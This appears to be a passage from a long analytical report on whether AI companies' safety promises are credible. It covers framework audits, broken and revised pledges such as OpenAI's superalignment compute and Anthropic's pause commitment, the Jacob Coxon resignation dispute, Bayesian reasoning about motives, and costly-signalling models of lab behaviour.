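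A count like this gives a detailed framework and an empty one equal weight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. The standard is deliberately high, but a company could score 54 per cent by copying the best existing provision on each criterion, so most companies could have promised far more without devising anything new.

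Almost no company committed to looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Many wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development. A company that later decides against a pause hasn't broken its word, because it only said it might consider one.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careful company would score badly if it wrote little, and good lawyers could help a careless company score well. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped the third-placed company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

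Their footnotes describe one of the more suspicious episodes. xAI's draft framework set specific capability limits above which extra precautions would apply to a model. The final version, from August 2025, left those limits out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking.

### Grades for conduct

The newest of these audits, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

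All nine companies did worst on existential safety, the institute's term for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and six failed. The experts also found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no safety framework, more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

The institute can't check what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies didn't complete its survey, and whether a company answered the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call the institute organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, so a low grade can partly reflect a disagreement about policy.

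The table compares the five labs that this report discusses most.

| Lab | White House indicators met, to end of 2024 | Score for safety framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the White House audit) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

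The audits rank the labs in roughly the same order, but the columns measure different things. The big labs could document most of what they had promised the White House. They did much worse when researchers asked whether their promises were specific or their precautions adequate. The industry will therefore look trustworthy if someone quotes only the first column and fraudulent if they quote only the second.

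### Broken, revised or too vague to break

Averages also don't show the differences between kinds of failure. A lab can break a promise without saying so, announce that it is changing the promise and explain why, or word the promise so loosely that nobody could show it was broken. The best-known cases include examples of each.

**OpenAI's computing power.** In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent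 and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise was also smaller than most people assumed. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. By July 2026, the 20 units promised to the team would be 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's 800. According to *Fortune*, the team didn't know whether it would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. OpenAI could have used this vagueness to delay providing the computing power, but it can't have meant to give most of it to a team that no longer existed. If *Fortune*'s sources were right, OpenAI quietly broke this promise.

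**OpenAI and the European Union.** When a company calls for regulation, people reasonably expect it to support regulation once it is proposed, though the call isn't exactly a promise. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper, published by *Time* the following June, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties of transparency and human oversight. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not give these systems that label, though it placed other duties on their makers.

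Critics often cite this paper as proof that Sam Altman asked for rules in public while fighting them in private. The dates don't quite support that, because OpenAI sent it eight months before he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. A better example is his remark in London about a week after the hearing that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, which he took back within days.

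Altman could also have wanted licences for the most powerful future models and still have honestly thought that the high-risk label was wrong for GPT-3. A general call for regulation is hard to break because it is compatible with opposing almost any particular bill. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. Anthropic's leaked draft bill raises the same problem because it was weaker than the framework the company had published.

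In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The policy had some effect. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it was not yet sure that the policy required them. But in the same month it reduced the range of dishonest insiders that its security had to withstand.

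In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause unilaterally in version 3.0. It argued that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but too few had. The company now says it would consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

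Anthropic revised this promise openly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the document, so anyone can see what changed and when. The Seoul commitments, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), permit such changes as long as the company publishes its reasons. Few other revisions were as easy to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether those changes were sensible corrections or retreats.

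Anthropic's argument is serious, but the company could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to stop when a model is too dangerous is valuable mainly because it would hold even if others didn't stop. Once the promise depends on what competitors do, it no longer protects people in that situation, when they would need it most. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges, and one of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

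**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The promise addresses a weakness that the institute's reviewers pointed out two months earlier. One of them wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". OpenAI had disclosed that its staff had already been using its model widely for some time when outsiders finished testing it.

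Anthropic has begun to keep its promise by letting in staff from METR. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, so people can judge OpenAI by the same terms. OpenAI will have kept its word when evaluators with that kind of access have published a judgement that the company had no power to block. For both labs, letting evaluators in is easier than letting them publish freely.

### Why a broken promise doesn't prove a lie

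A promise is insincere if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, and what happens later is only indirect evidence of that intention. OpenAI's leaders may have meant to give the superalignment team its computing power, then found that they needed the chips to serve ChatGPT's customers. The people who make a promise also often don't control the budget later. Sutskever and Leike helped announce the 20 per cent pledge, and it would be odd to accuse them of insincerity.

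Records from the time would be much better evidence. If OpenAI's plans for 2024 set aside a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, and somebody later took it away, the promise was probably sincere. If no plan ever mentioned it, the company was at best careless about whether what it said was true.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a lab's next promise mainly needs to know whether the lab will keep it, and a lab can break a promise it meant. In an invented example, 80 in every 100 labs mean their promises. Sincere labs keep 60 per cent of the promises that turn out to be expensive, and insincere labs keep 10 per cent. If each lab makes one expensive promise, the sincere labs will break 32 and the insincere labs will break 18.

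So 64 per cent of the labs that broke a promise had meant to keep it, and calling them all liars would be wrong in most cases. Yet a lab that has broken a promise has a 42 per cent chance of keeping its next expensive one, compared with 50 per cent for a lab about which nothing is known. It is therefore reasonable to trust the lab less without accusing it of anything. Even if a lab were known to be sincere, people should expect it to break four in ten of its expensive promises.

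Revising a promise openly deserves more credit than breaking it quietly, because people find out in time to protect themselves. Customers and legislators who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause could stop doing so in February 2026. People outside OpenAI had no such chance with its superalignment promise until the team had gone. But openness about one change doesn't make another less likely, so people should still ask what the company would do if its new policy became as inconvenient as the old one.

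### What people lost by believing

Many of the promises above may have been sincere, so it would be wrong to count every failed promise as a false negative (a sham accepted as sincere). But the people who relied on a failed promise lost the same things either way, and their losses give some idea of the harm done by believing too readily.

The White House commitments may have delayed regulation. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Axios points out that the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. A legislator who thought in 2023 that the labs had already agreed to test their models and protect their weights had less reason to hurry. Nobody has shown that Congress would have acted sooner without the pledges, but if it would have, the public lost up to three years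 of enforceable rules.

They certainly lost information, as Grok 4's users did in the six weeks before xAI published its model card. The public also can't tell which of the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights have good security. If thieves copy a model's weights, its developer can't get them back, so learning afterwards that the security was bad would do little good.

Money and talent may also have gone to the wrong place. A researcher who joined OpenAI because of the superalignment team could have worked somewhere that had the computing power. A foundation might have decided that the problem no longer needed its money because one of the richest labs had promised to spend so much on it. OpenAI still benefited from the announcement. The Midas Project makes the same complaint about the Seoul signatories, whose reputations benefited from their promises on the day they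 signed.

The promises did, however, give critics a standard to hold companies to, as they did with xAI over Grok 4. California has also made the frameworks partly enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to make weaker commitments, such as writing "may consider" instead of "will".

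### Using the record to judge a new promise

A base rate is how often something happens in cases of a certain kind, before considering the details of a particular case. The audits don't give one base rate that applies to all safety promises. An average like 53 per cent combines promises to describe a model with promises to guard it from spies, and a new claim will resemble one kind much more than the other.

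AI labs have a fairly good record on promises to publish something, but a poor one on promises to hold back. All five labs in the table published a safety framework, though some were late, and 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had done so by the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four also reversed earlier bans on military use of their models.

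The four retreats do not show that labs always abandon a promise once it becomes expensive. Anthropic gave up its business with the Pentagon rather than drop its two remaining limits on military use, and labs have sometimes paused training without having promised to. Journalists and auditors are also more likely to notice a promise that a lab breaks than one it keeps. Several of the labs now make their own restraint depend on what their competitors do, so one lab's retreat gives the others an excuse. The four retreats are therefore weaker evidence than four independent cases would be.

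The record also cannot show what a lab does in private, whether it would have acted the same way without the promise, or whether its leaders meant what they said. To prove that a promise was insincere, an accuser needs evidence about that particular promise.

The base rates can still help predict how labs will treat embedded evaluators. Letting METR's staff into the building is like publishing a framework, and the record suggests that labs usually keep promises of that kind, though sometimes late. Delaying a profitable model because the evaluators consider it unsafe is much more like a pause. The record alone suggests that both labs will admit their evaluators, but it gives much less reason to expect either to wait for their approval before releasing a model that a competitor is about to match.

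## When does a suspected motive count against what someone says?

An accuser who can't show what a lab's leaders privately believed will usually point to what they gain. This can lead to what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule while dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but other chemists could test the idea, and it turned out to be right.

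Bringing up the source isn't always a fallacy, though. If the only evidence that a used car has never crashed is the dealer's word, the dealer's commission matters a great deal. In James Boswell's biography of him, Samuel Johnson compares testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which does the same damage even if a child shoots it.

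The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on personal attacks and bias in argument, examined when a charge of bias is legitimate. In one of his examples, Wilma argues that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is president of a coal company. Walton thinks this is a fair point, because a biased person is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides, and Wilma should now expect harder questions. But it doesn't refute her argument, and if she has good measurements of acid rain, they still count as evidence.

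Walton thought that anyone assessing a charge of bias should ask what evidence supports it and what kind of conversation the speakers are having. Nobody expects an advertisement or a defence lawyer to present both sides, so there is no point in exposing them as partisan. Partisanship becomes a fault when somebody claims to be weighing the evidence neutrally. The same one-sided sentence would be much worse in a lab's risk report than in a speech by its lobbyist.

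Claims about AI safety differ in how far outsiders can check them. When a chief executive says that fear of extinction keeps him awake, listeners have only his word for it, so his interests matter. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Anthropic's Mythos model could hack, people could learn the results without trusting Anthropic. Many claims fall in between. For example, every figure in a model card may be correct, but the lab chose which tests to publish. A motive to sell the model is then a good reason to ask which results are missing, but not to disbelieve the published ones.

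### How far a motive should move suspicion

Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much a motive should count. The figures in the examples below are illustrative.

Suppose that 100 of 200 speakers are insincere, and that 90 of those 100 profit from what they say. Suppose that 70 of the 100 sincere speakers also profit, since people often work in a field they care about. Then 160 speakers profit, and 90 of them are insincere. If all you know about a speaker is that they profit, your suspicion that they are insincere should rise from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent.

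Suppose you learn instead that the speaker lobbied against the rule they had publicly asked for. This is true of 60 of the insincere speakers but only 10 of the sincere ones, who may have thought the bill was badly drafted. Of those 70 people, 60 are insincere, so the probability that the speaker is insincere rises to 86 per cent.

| What you learn | Chance if insincere | Chance if sincere | Suspicion, starting from 50% | Suspicion, starting from 30% |
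|---|---|---|---|---|
| They used a press officer | 80% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| They profit from the claim | 90% | 70% | 56% | 36% |
| They lobbied against the rule they publicly asked for | 60% | 10% | 86% | 72% |

A fact about a speaker is evidence of insincerity to the extent that it is more common among insincere people than among sincere ones. This is why the lobbying is much better evidence than the profit, even though fewer insincere speakers lobbied than profited. Accusers often ask only whether a fraud would behave this way, but they also need to ask how often an honest person would.

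Several weak facts can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Five independent facts, each as weak as the profit motive, would raise suspicion from 50 per cent to 78. But suppose the five facts are that a speaker works for a lab, owns its shares, receives a bonus when they rise, speaks at its events and has friends there. The last four mostly follow from the first, so all five together should raise suspicion little beyond the 56 per cent that one fact supports.

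Accusers also tend to leave out how common safety-washing is to begin with. Suppose that 30 of 100 safety claims are safety-washing and 70 are sincere. An accuser who treats common facts as proof flags 90 per cent of the safety-washing and half of the sincere claims, which comes to 27 correct accusations and 35 false ones. Only about 44 per cent of her accusations are correct.

A second accuser waits for evidence as strong as the lobbying, and flags 60 per cent of the insincere claims and 10 per cent of the sincere ones. He is right 18 times and wrong seven times, so his accusations deserve far more attention than the first accuser's. However, he misses 12 of the insincere claims, while she missed only three.

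Nobody knows what share of safety claims are washing, and how often an accuser is right depends heavily on it. If 70 of the 100 claims were washing, the first accuser would be right 63 times and wrong 15 times. So someone who already thinks most safety claims are shams will find her reliable, and may then count her accusations as further proof of that belief.

### Charges that nothing could disprove

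Suppose a lab pauses the training of a new model, and a critic calls the pause marketing. If the same critic would have called the lab hypocritical for ignoring its own warnings had it carried on, then neither choice could have counted in its favour.

Probability doesn't allow a critic to become more suspicious of a lab both when it pauses and when it carries on. Suppose a sincere lab has a 50 per cent chance of pausing, an insincere one has a 20 per cent chance, and the critic initially thinks the two equally likely. A pause should lower the critic's suspicion that the lab is insincere to 29 per cent, and carrying on should raise it to 62 per cent. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 50 per cent, the critic's starting point. The average matches the starting point whatever the figures, so if one outcome would raise suspicion, the other must lower it. A critic whose suspicion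 rises either way isn't learning anything from what the lab does.

A critic may still have good reason to discount a particular pause. A lab might stop for a week because it is waiting for new chips, and then issue a press release about responsibility. An insincere lab would do that at least as readily as a sincere one. The critic can keep the charge testable by saying beforehand what would count as evidence of sincerity, such as a three-month delay that outside evaluators confirm and that makes the lab miss a product launch. Anthropic's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late would fail that test, but the company would know what standard it had to meet.

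The two halves of the charge often come from different people. One critic says that pauses are marketing, another says that carrying on is hypocrisy, and the facts could refute either view. But a reader who adopts both has a position that no facts could refute. A lab can end up in a similar position if it treats every dangerous incident as proof that it was right to warn people, and every quiet year as proof that its precautions work.

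### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

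Some people on the political right soon claimed that Coxon was a plant whose job was to scare lawmakers into regulating AI. The *Washington Post* reported that they had "little evidence". Ann Althouse observed in her blog post *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), which takes its title from Coxon's reply to the charge, that "little evidence" means there is some. She is right, and the useful question is how much evidence there is.

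David Sacks, who has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, set out the case on the *All-In* podcast. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) includes a French translation of podcast remarks calling Coxon's resignation an orchestrated manoeuvre. Amuse on X, a column by Alexander Muse, gives the fullest list of supposed proofs. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story at 7:46 p.m., 18 minutes before Coxon's thread. Within 15 minutes, three advocates of AI regulation had shared the thread: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

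Muse then reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund associated with the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Muse lists a third grant, of $1.635 million to the AI Policy Institute, but doesn't explain how the institute is connected to Wildeford's similarly named employer. Townhall (2026) adds that Coxon had, by most accounts, worked at Anthropic for less than two months, and that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor.

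About two weeks later, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been working with Coxon. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September.

More established news outlets confirm some of this. The most useful report is a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Coxon, which Hindustan Times ran as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that Coxon meant what he wrote and wanted many people to read it.

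| Fact offered as proof | What other reporting supports | How likely if he was sincere |
|---|---|---|
| The *Journal* had the story first | The paper interviewed him about leaving, as InfoCom relates; the exact times come from his accusers | Very likely, since people who resign in order to warn the public want press coverage |
| Advocates shared the thread within minutes | He had asked people in AI safety for advice, and they quickly spread his statements, according to Hindustan Times | Very likely |
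| The account was new and almost empty | He had barely any presence online before | Likely for a private person |
| The advocates' groups had grants from an Anthropic investor | The *Journal* confirms only that some of the groups' funders have ties to effective altruism | Certain, if the sums are right, because the grants came before his resignation |
| A communications firm sought interviews for him | Pirate Wires is the only original source; neither he nor the firm answered its questions | Quite likely once millions of people had read the thread |
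| He had been at Anthropic for less than two months | Axios reported four months | Unusual, but also unusual for an insincere person |

(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give money to AI safety.)

The grants are no evidence about what Coxon believed, though they sound damning, because Tallinn's fund would have given Encode the same money in 2025 whether Coxon later resigned out of conviction, resigned as a stunt or kept his job. They may give a reason to ask about Encode's independence. Muse himself concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

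The newspaper story, the quick support and the interviews all follow from Coxon having planned his announcement with help, so together they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. People also investigate only the resignations that become famous. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school, left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later posted a similar warning, but far fewer people have heard of him. If most resignations that attract this much attention involve some planning, we should expect to find planning behind any one of them.

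### What Coxon said about the planning

Coxon told the *Journal* that he had decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

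Coxon's answer to Fox News is harder to defend. On 9 September Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out", and he said, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, a firm was trying to book interviews for him that day. The email is from the day after the thread, so it doesn't contradict what he told the *Post*, which concerned only the time before he posted. But Baier's question had no such limit, so RedState's columnist is right that the distinction doesn't justify that answer. Althouse makes a similar complaint about the narrower denial to the *Post*, listing "work", "organizations" and "before" as possible loopholes.

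Coxon may have thought Baier was asking who was behind his decision to resign, or he may not yet have agreed anything with the firm. He may also have known he had help and wanted to appear to be acting alone. That would be a good reason to distrust what he says about his publicity, but a weaker reason to think he was lying about his fear of AI, because a sincere campaigner might hide a publicist for the same reason an insincere one would.

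*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on a conservative forum, reproduces Pirate Wires' announcement of its story. It includes an unconfirmed claim from a single source that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warns that AI could kill everyone. If true, the claim would mean that the firm knew of the announcement beforehand, and would make Coxon's statement to the *Post* harder to believe. But Soares's sincerity isn't in much doubt, and his involvement gives no reason to suspect that Coxon disagrees with him.

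### Staged and sincere at once

A campaign can be both organised and sincere, but most people arguing about Coxon treat "organised" and "insincere" as the same thing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has little patience with predictions of doom, is a better guide here than either side's partisans. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he says he thinks the resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy", but also that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". A commenter on Althouse's blog made the same point while attacking Coxon, asking why anybody expected coordinated campaigns to come only from people who don't believe in them.

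People often organise publicity for things they believe in. A charity that wants to stop malaria will tell reporters about its report before publishing it, ask supporters to share it and perhaps hire a press firm. It would be negligent not to. The public can fairly ask the charity to admit that it did these things.

Goertzel also complains that Coxon was a long-time believer in AI doom who took jobs at the labs and then chose his moment. This has some support, since the scholarship came from a programme for people concerned with the long-term future, and Coxon told the *Journal* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had influenced him as a schoolboy. If Goertzel is right, that counts against the idea that Coxon suddenly became frightened by his own work. It also makes Coxon more likely to be sincere, because someone who has feared something for years is probably not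 pretending to fear it now.

Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning his exit. But a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher", and a friend recalled telling him that pretraining might be dangerous and failing to persuade him to give it up. People who believe the theory can treat his silence as cover, since an infiltrator would also have kept quiet. If he had campaigned noisily at OpenAI, they could have cited that instead. Muse is more careful than Sacks here, and admits that the scholarship and a fellowship at a London political-technology network "fit either story".

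His finances don't fit the supposed plot very well either. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving. According to Free Press Journal, he was two months short of receiving any shares, so someone after money would have done better to wait. He still has equity in OpenAI, which could give him a motive to damage Anthropic, but he accused both companies in the same post. He also told the *Journal* that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, though he no longer thought any company could safely build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

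His former colleagues faced the opposite charge, that they were hypocrites for staying. Zeteo, a left-wing news site, collected statements from AI researchers who agreed with Coxon, most of whom still worked at the labs, and mocked them for it. It asked an Anthropic employee who had talked of burning his equity whether he would do so when the company sold shares. It remarked that the employer of an OpenAI safety worker spends millions lobbying against regulation. Zeteo didn't call Coxon a plant, and it was fair to ask, as it did, why these researchers had taken so long to speak up. But if a reader accepts both that Coxon was a plant and that the researchers who stayed were hypocrites, no employee of an AI lab could ever give a believable warning.

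### What people had to take on trust

Sacks's best objection was about what Coxon had revealed, not about timing or grants. He asked for the documents, the data or the incident that Anthropic had covered up, and there weren't any. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because, he says, he only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

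A bare warning like this is testimony, so by Walton's standard it was reasonable to ask about his interests.

However, Coxon's most striking claim was about what his colleagues think, and they could answer for themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Once he and others had said such things under their own names, readers no longer had to rely on Coxon's word that some people at the labs are frightened. The replies don't show how many of their colleagues share the fear, because people who agree with a famous post are more likely to answer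 it.

Sincerity doesn't show that they are right to be frightened, since sincere experts have been wrong before. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts look to incidents already on record, which they think call for tighter oversight but not panic. A legislator could examine those incidents and decide how to respond without forming an opinion of Jacob Coxon.

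### Who spread the charge against him?

The people who called Coxon's resignation a "psyop", or psychological operation, also had interests. Tyler Johnston looked into them in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (25 September 2026). He concluded that the accusation fitted the accusers at least as well as the people they accused.

With the help of AI tools, Johnston searched X for keywords and collected more than 10,000 posts. He identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against AI safety advocates and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the evaluator METR, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but all nine rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Four days after the resignation,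 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, and Johnston thinks it also contributed, particularly to the attacks on METR.

Many of the most active accounts had ties to one another. They belonged to the White House, the *All-In* podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that oppose AI regulation, including Leading the Future, which the firm helps fund. Johnston also found frequent posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

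His method can show that people with an interest in weak regulation were among the loudest critics, but not how much of the backlash they produced, because he picked accounts that were already promoting it. Someone who searched for the loudest accounts defending Coxon would presumably find Encode and the AI Futures Project, and could draw an equally suggestive diagram of their donors. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to draw the public's attention to AI risk.

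The arithmetic applies to his accusation too. A sincere opponent of AI rules would quite likely have ties to the industry, because people who think AI will do enormous good tend to invest in it or work on it. Sincere opponents would also almost certainly all start posting in the same week, when the same thread had just drawn 173 million views and lawmakers were quoting it. The ties and the timing are therefore weak evidence of whether Sacks and his allies believe what they say.

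Johnston asks whether the backlash was earnest scepticism or a coordinated campaign. As with Coxon, it could have been both. Evidence of coordination would include shared talking points, a common schedule or undisclosed payments to commentators. Johnston says some tabloid articles look as if somebody may have planted them, but that impression is no better evidence than Muse's suspicion about three advocates who happened to be online on a Tuesday evening.

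Johnston also has a side in this, since he founded The Midas Project, the watchdog group that checked whether companies had kept their Seoul promises. The group has an obvious interest in making opponents of regulation look as if they were paid for their views. That interest matters for the choices behind his count of posts, such as which words to search for, which accounts to include and what qualifies as a tie to the industry. It doesn't alter the count itself, which someone else could repeat. A fairer test would fix those rules in advance and apply them to both sides, so that a grant from Tallinn's fund and a cheque from Andreessen Horowitz count equally as ties.

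Regardless of anyone's sincerity, the two campaigns differ in that Coxon was a private individual, while some of the accounts in Johnston's study represent the government. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". He may well believe it, but a president can act on that belief by leaving the technology unregulated, so the public needs to hear his evidence about AI more than a theory about his motives.

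## What happens to costly signals when nobody believes them?

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned, and his critics still called the resignation a stunt. If people respond to every expensive act this way, labs and their employees have less reason to perform one. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence modeled when an expensive act can reveal something hidden, and his model also shows how disbelief can end such acts.

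In Spence's model of hiring, an employer can't see which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. A degree can therefore reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful. This works only if the extra pay graduates earn makes studying worthwhile for able people but not for everyone else.

### A delay that only one lab can afford

Suppose two labs have each finished a model and could delay its release by three months for safety tests. The delay costs the sincere lab only $40 million, because it would otherwise have to do much of this testing after release. The insincere lab has no use for the tests and loses $100 million in sales. A reputation for caution attracts customers and recruits, and is worth $70 million to either lab.

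If the public believes any lab that delays, the sincere lab gains 3 by delaying and the insincere one would lose 3. So only the sincere lab delays, and the public is right to believe it.

If the public becomes suspicious and gives a lab only a fraction, *t*, of the credit, a delay earns 7*t*. The sincere lab then delays only if 7*t* is greater than 4, so *t* must be above about 0.57. If people give half the credit, a delay earns 3.5 but loses the lab 4, so the lab releases its model on time. Neither lab delays. A cynic who said that labs never put safety first sees what he expected, and he can't tell that disbelief like his helped cause it.

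The cynic may also be right. If the public is so alarmed about AI that a reputation for caution is worth 12, the insincere lab will give up 10 to get one. Both labs then delay, so the delay doesn't show which one is sincere. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists this among the problems with signals, since a signal's meaning can change once people have a bad reason to send it.

A moderate amount of doubt solves that problem. When a reputation is worth 12, both labs delay if *t* is above 0.83, but only the sincere lab delays if *t* is between 0.33 and 0.83.

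| Value of being believed | Credit the public gives | Sincere lab | Insincere lab | What a delay reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | Delays | Releases | Sincerity |
| 7 | 50% | Releases | Releases | Nobody delays |
| 12 | 100% | Delays | Delays | Nothing |
| 12 | 50% | Delays | Releases | Sincerity |
| 12 | 25% | Releases | Releases | Nobody delays |

The example assumes that labs delay only for the credit. If preventing an accident is worth 5 to a lab's leaders for its own sake, they will accept a cost of 4 even if everybody calls them frauds. If it is worth 2, they need some credit, but *t* only has to be about 0.29. So disbelief most affects labs that care somewhat about safety and also have investors to satisfy, which may well describe most labs.

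### "Decoding Intentions" and the OpenAI board

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023. They sort costly signals into four kinds according to when the sender incurs the cost. The last column of the table adds a way an insincere lab might cheat.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI | How a lab might cheat |
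|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models | Word the promise vaguely |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing | Build what it needed anyway |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Verification that continues for years | Stop when people lose interest |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can recover some later | Research into models that people can interpret | Choose research that also improves the product |

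A lab that keeps a promise avoids the penalty for breaking it, so it loses little by making one that nobody believes. A delay costs even an honest lab money. Widespread disbelief should therefore end delays sooner than promises, leaving the public with the signals that are easiest to fake.

CSET also warns that signals are noisy, and that officials who don't understand the technology may misread them. The paper soon caused a quarrel about its authors' intentions. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and one of the case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. It linked the release of ChatGPT to a rush among competitors to cut corners, and treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude, as a sign of restraint.

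That November, the *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman had told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner. He thought the paper had damaged OpenAI while a federal agency was investigating the company, because criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said Altman had misled other directors to try to remove her from the board.

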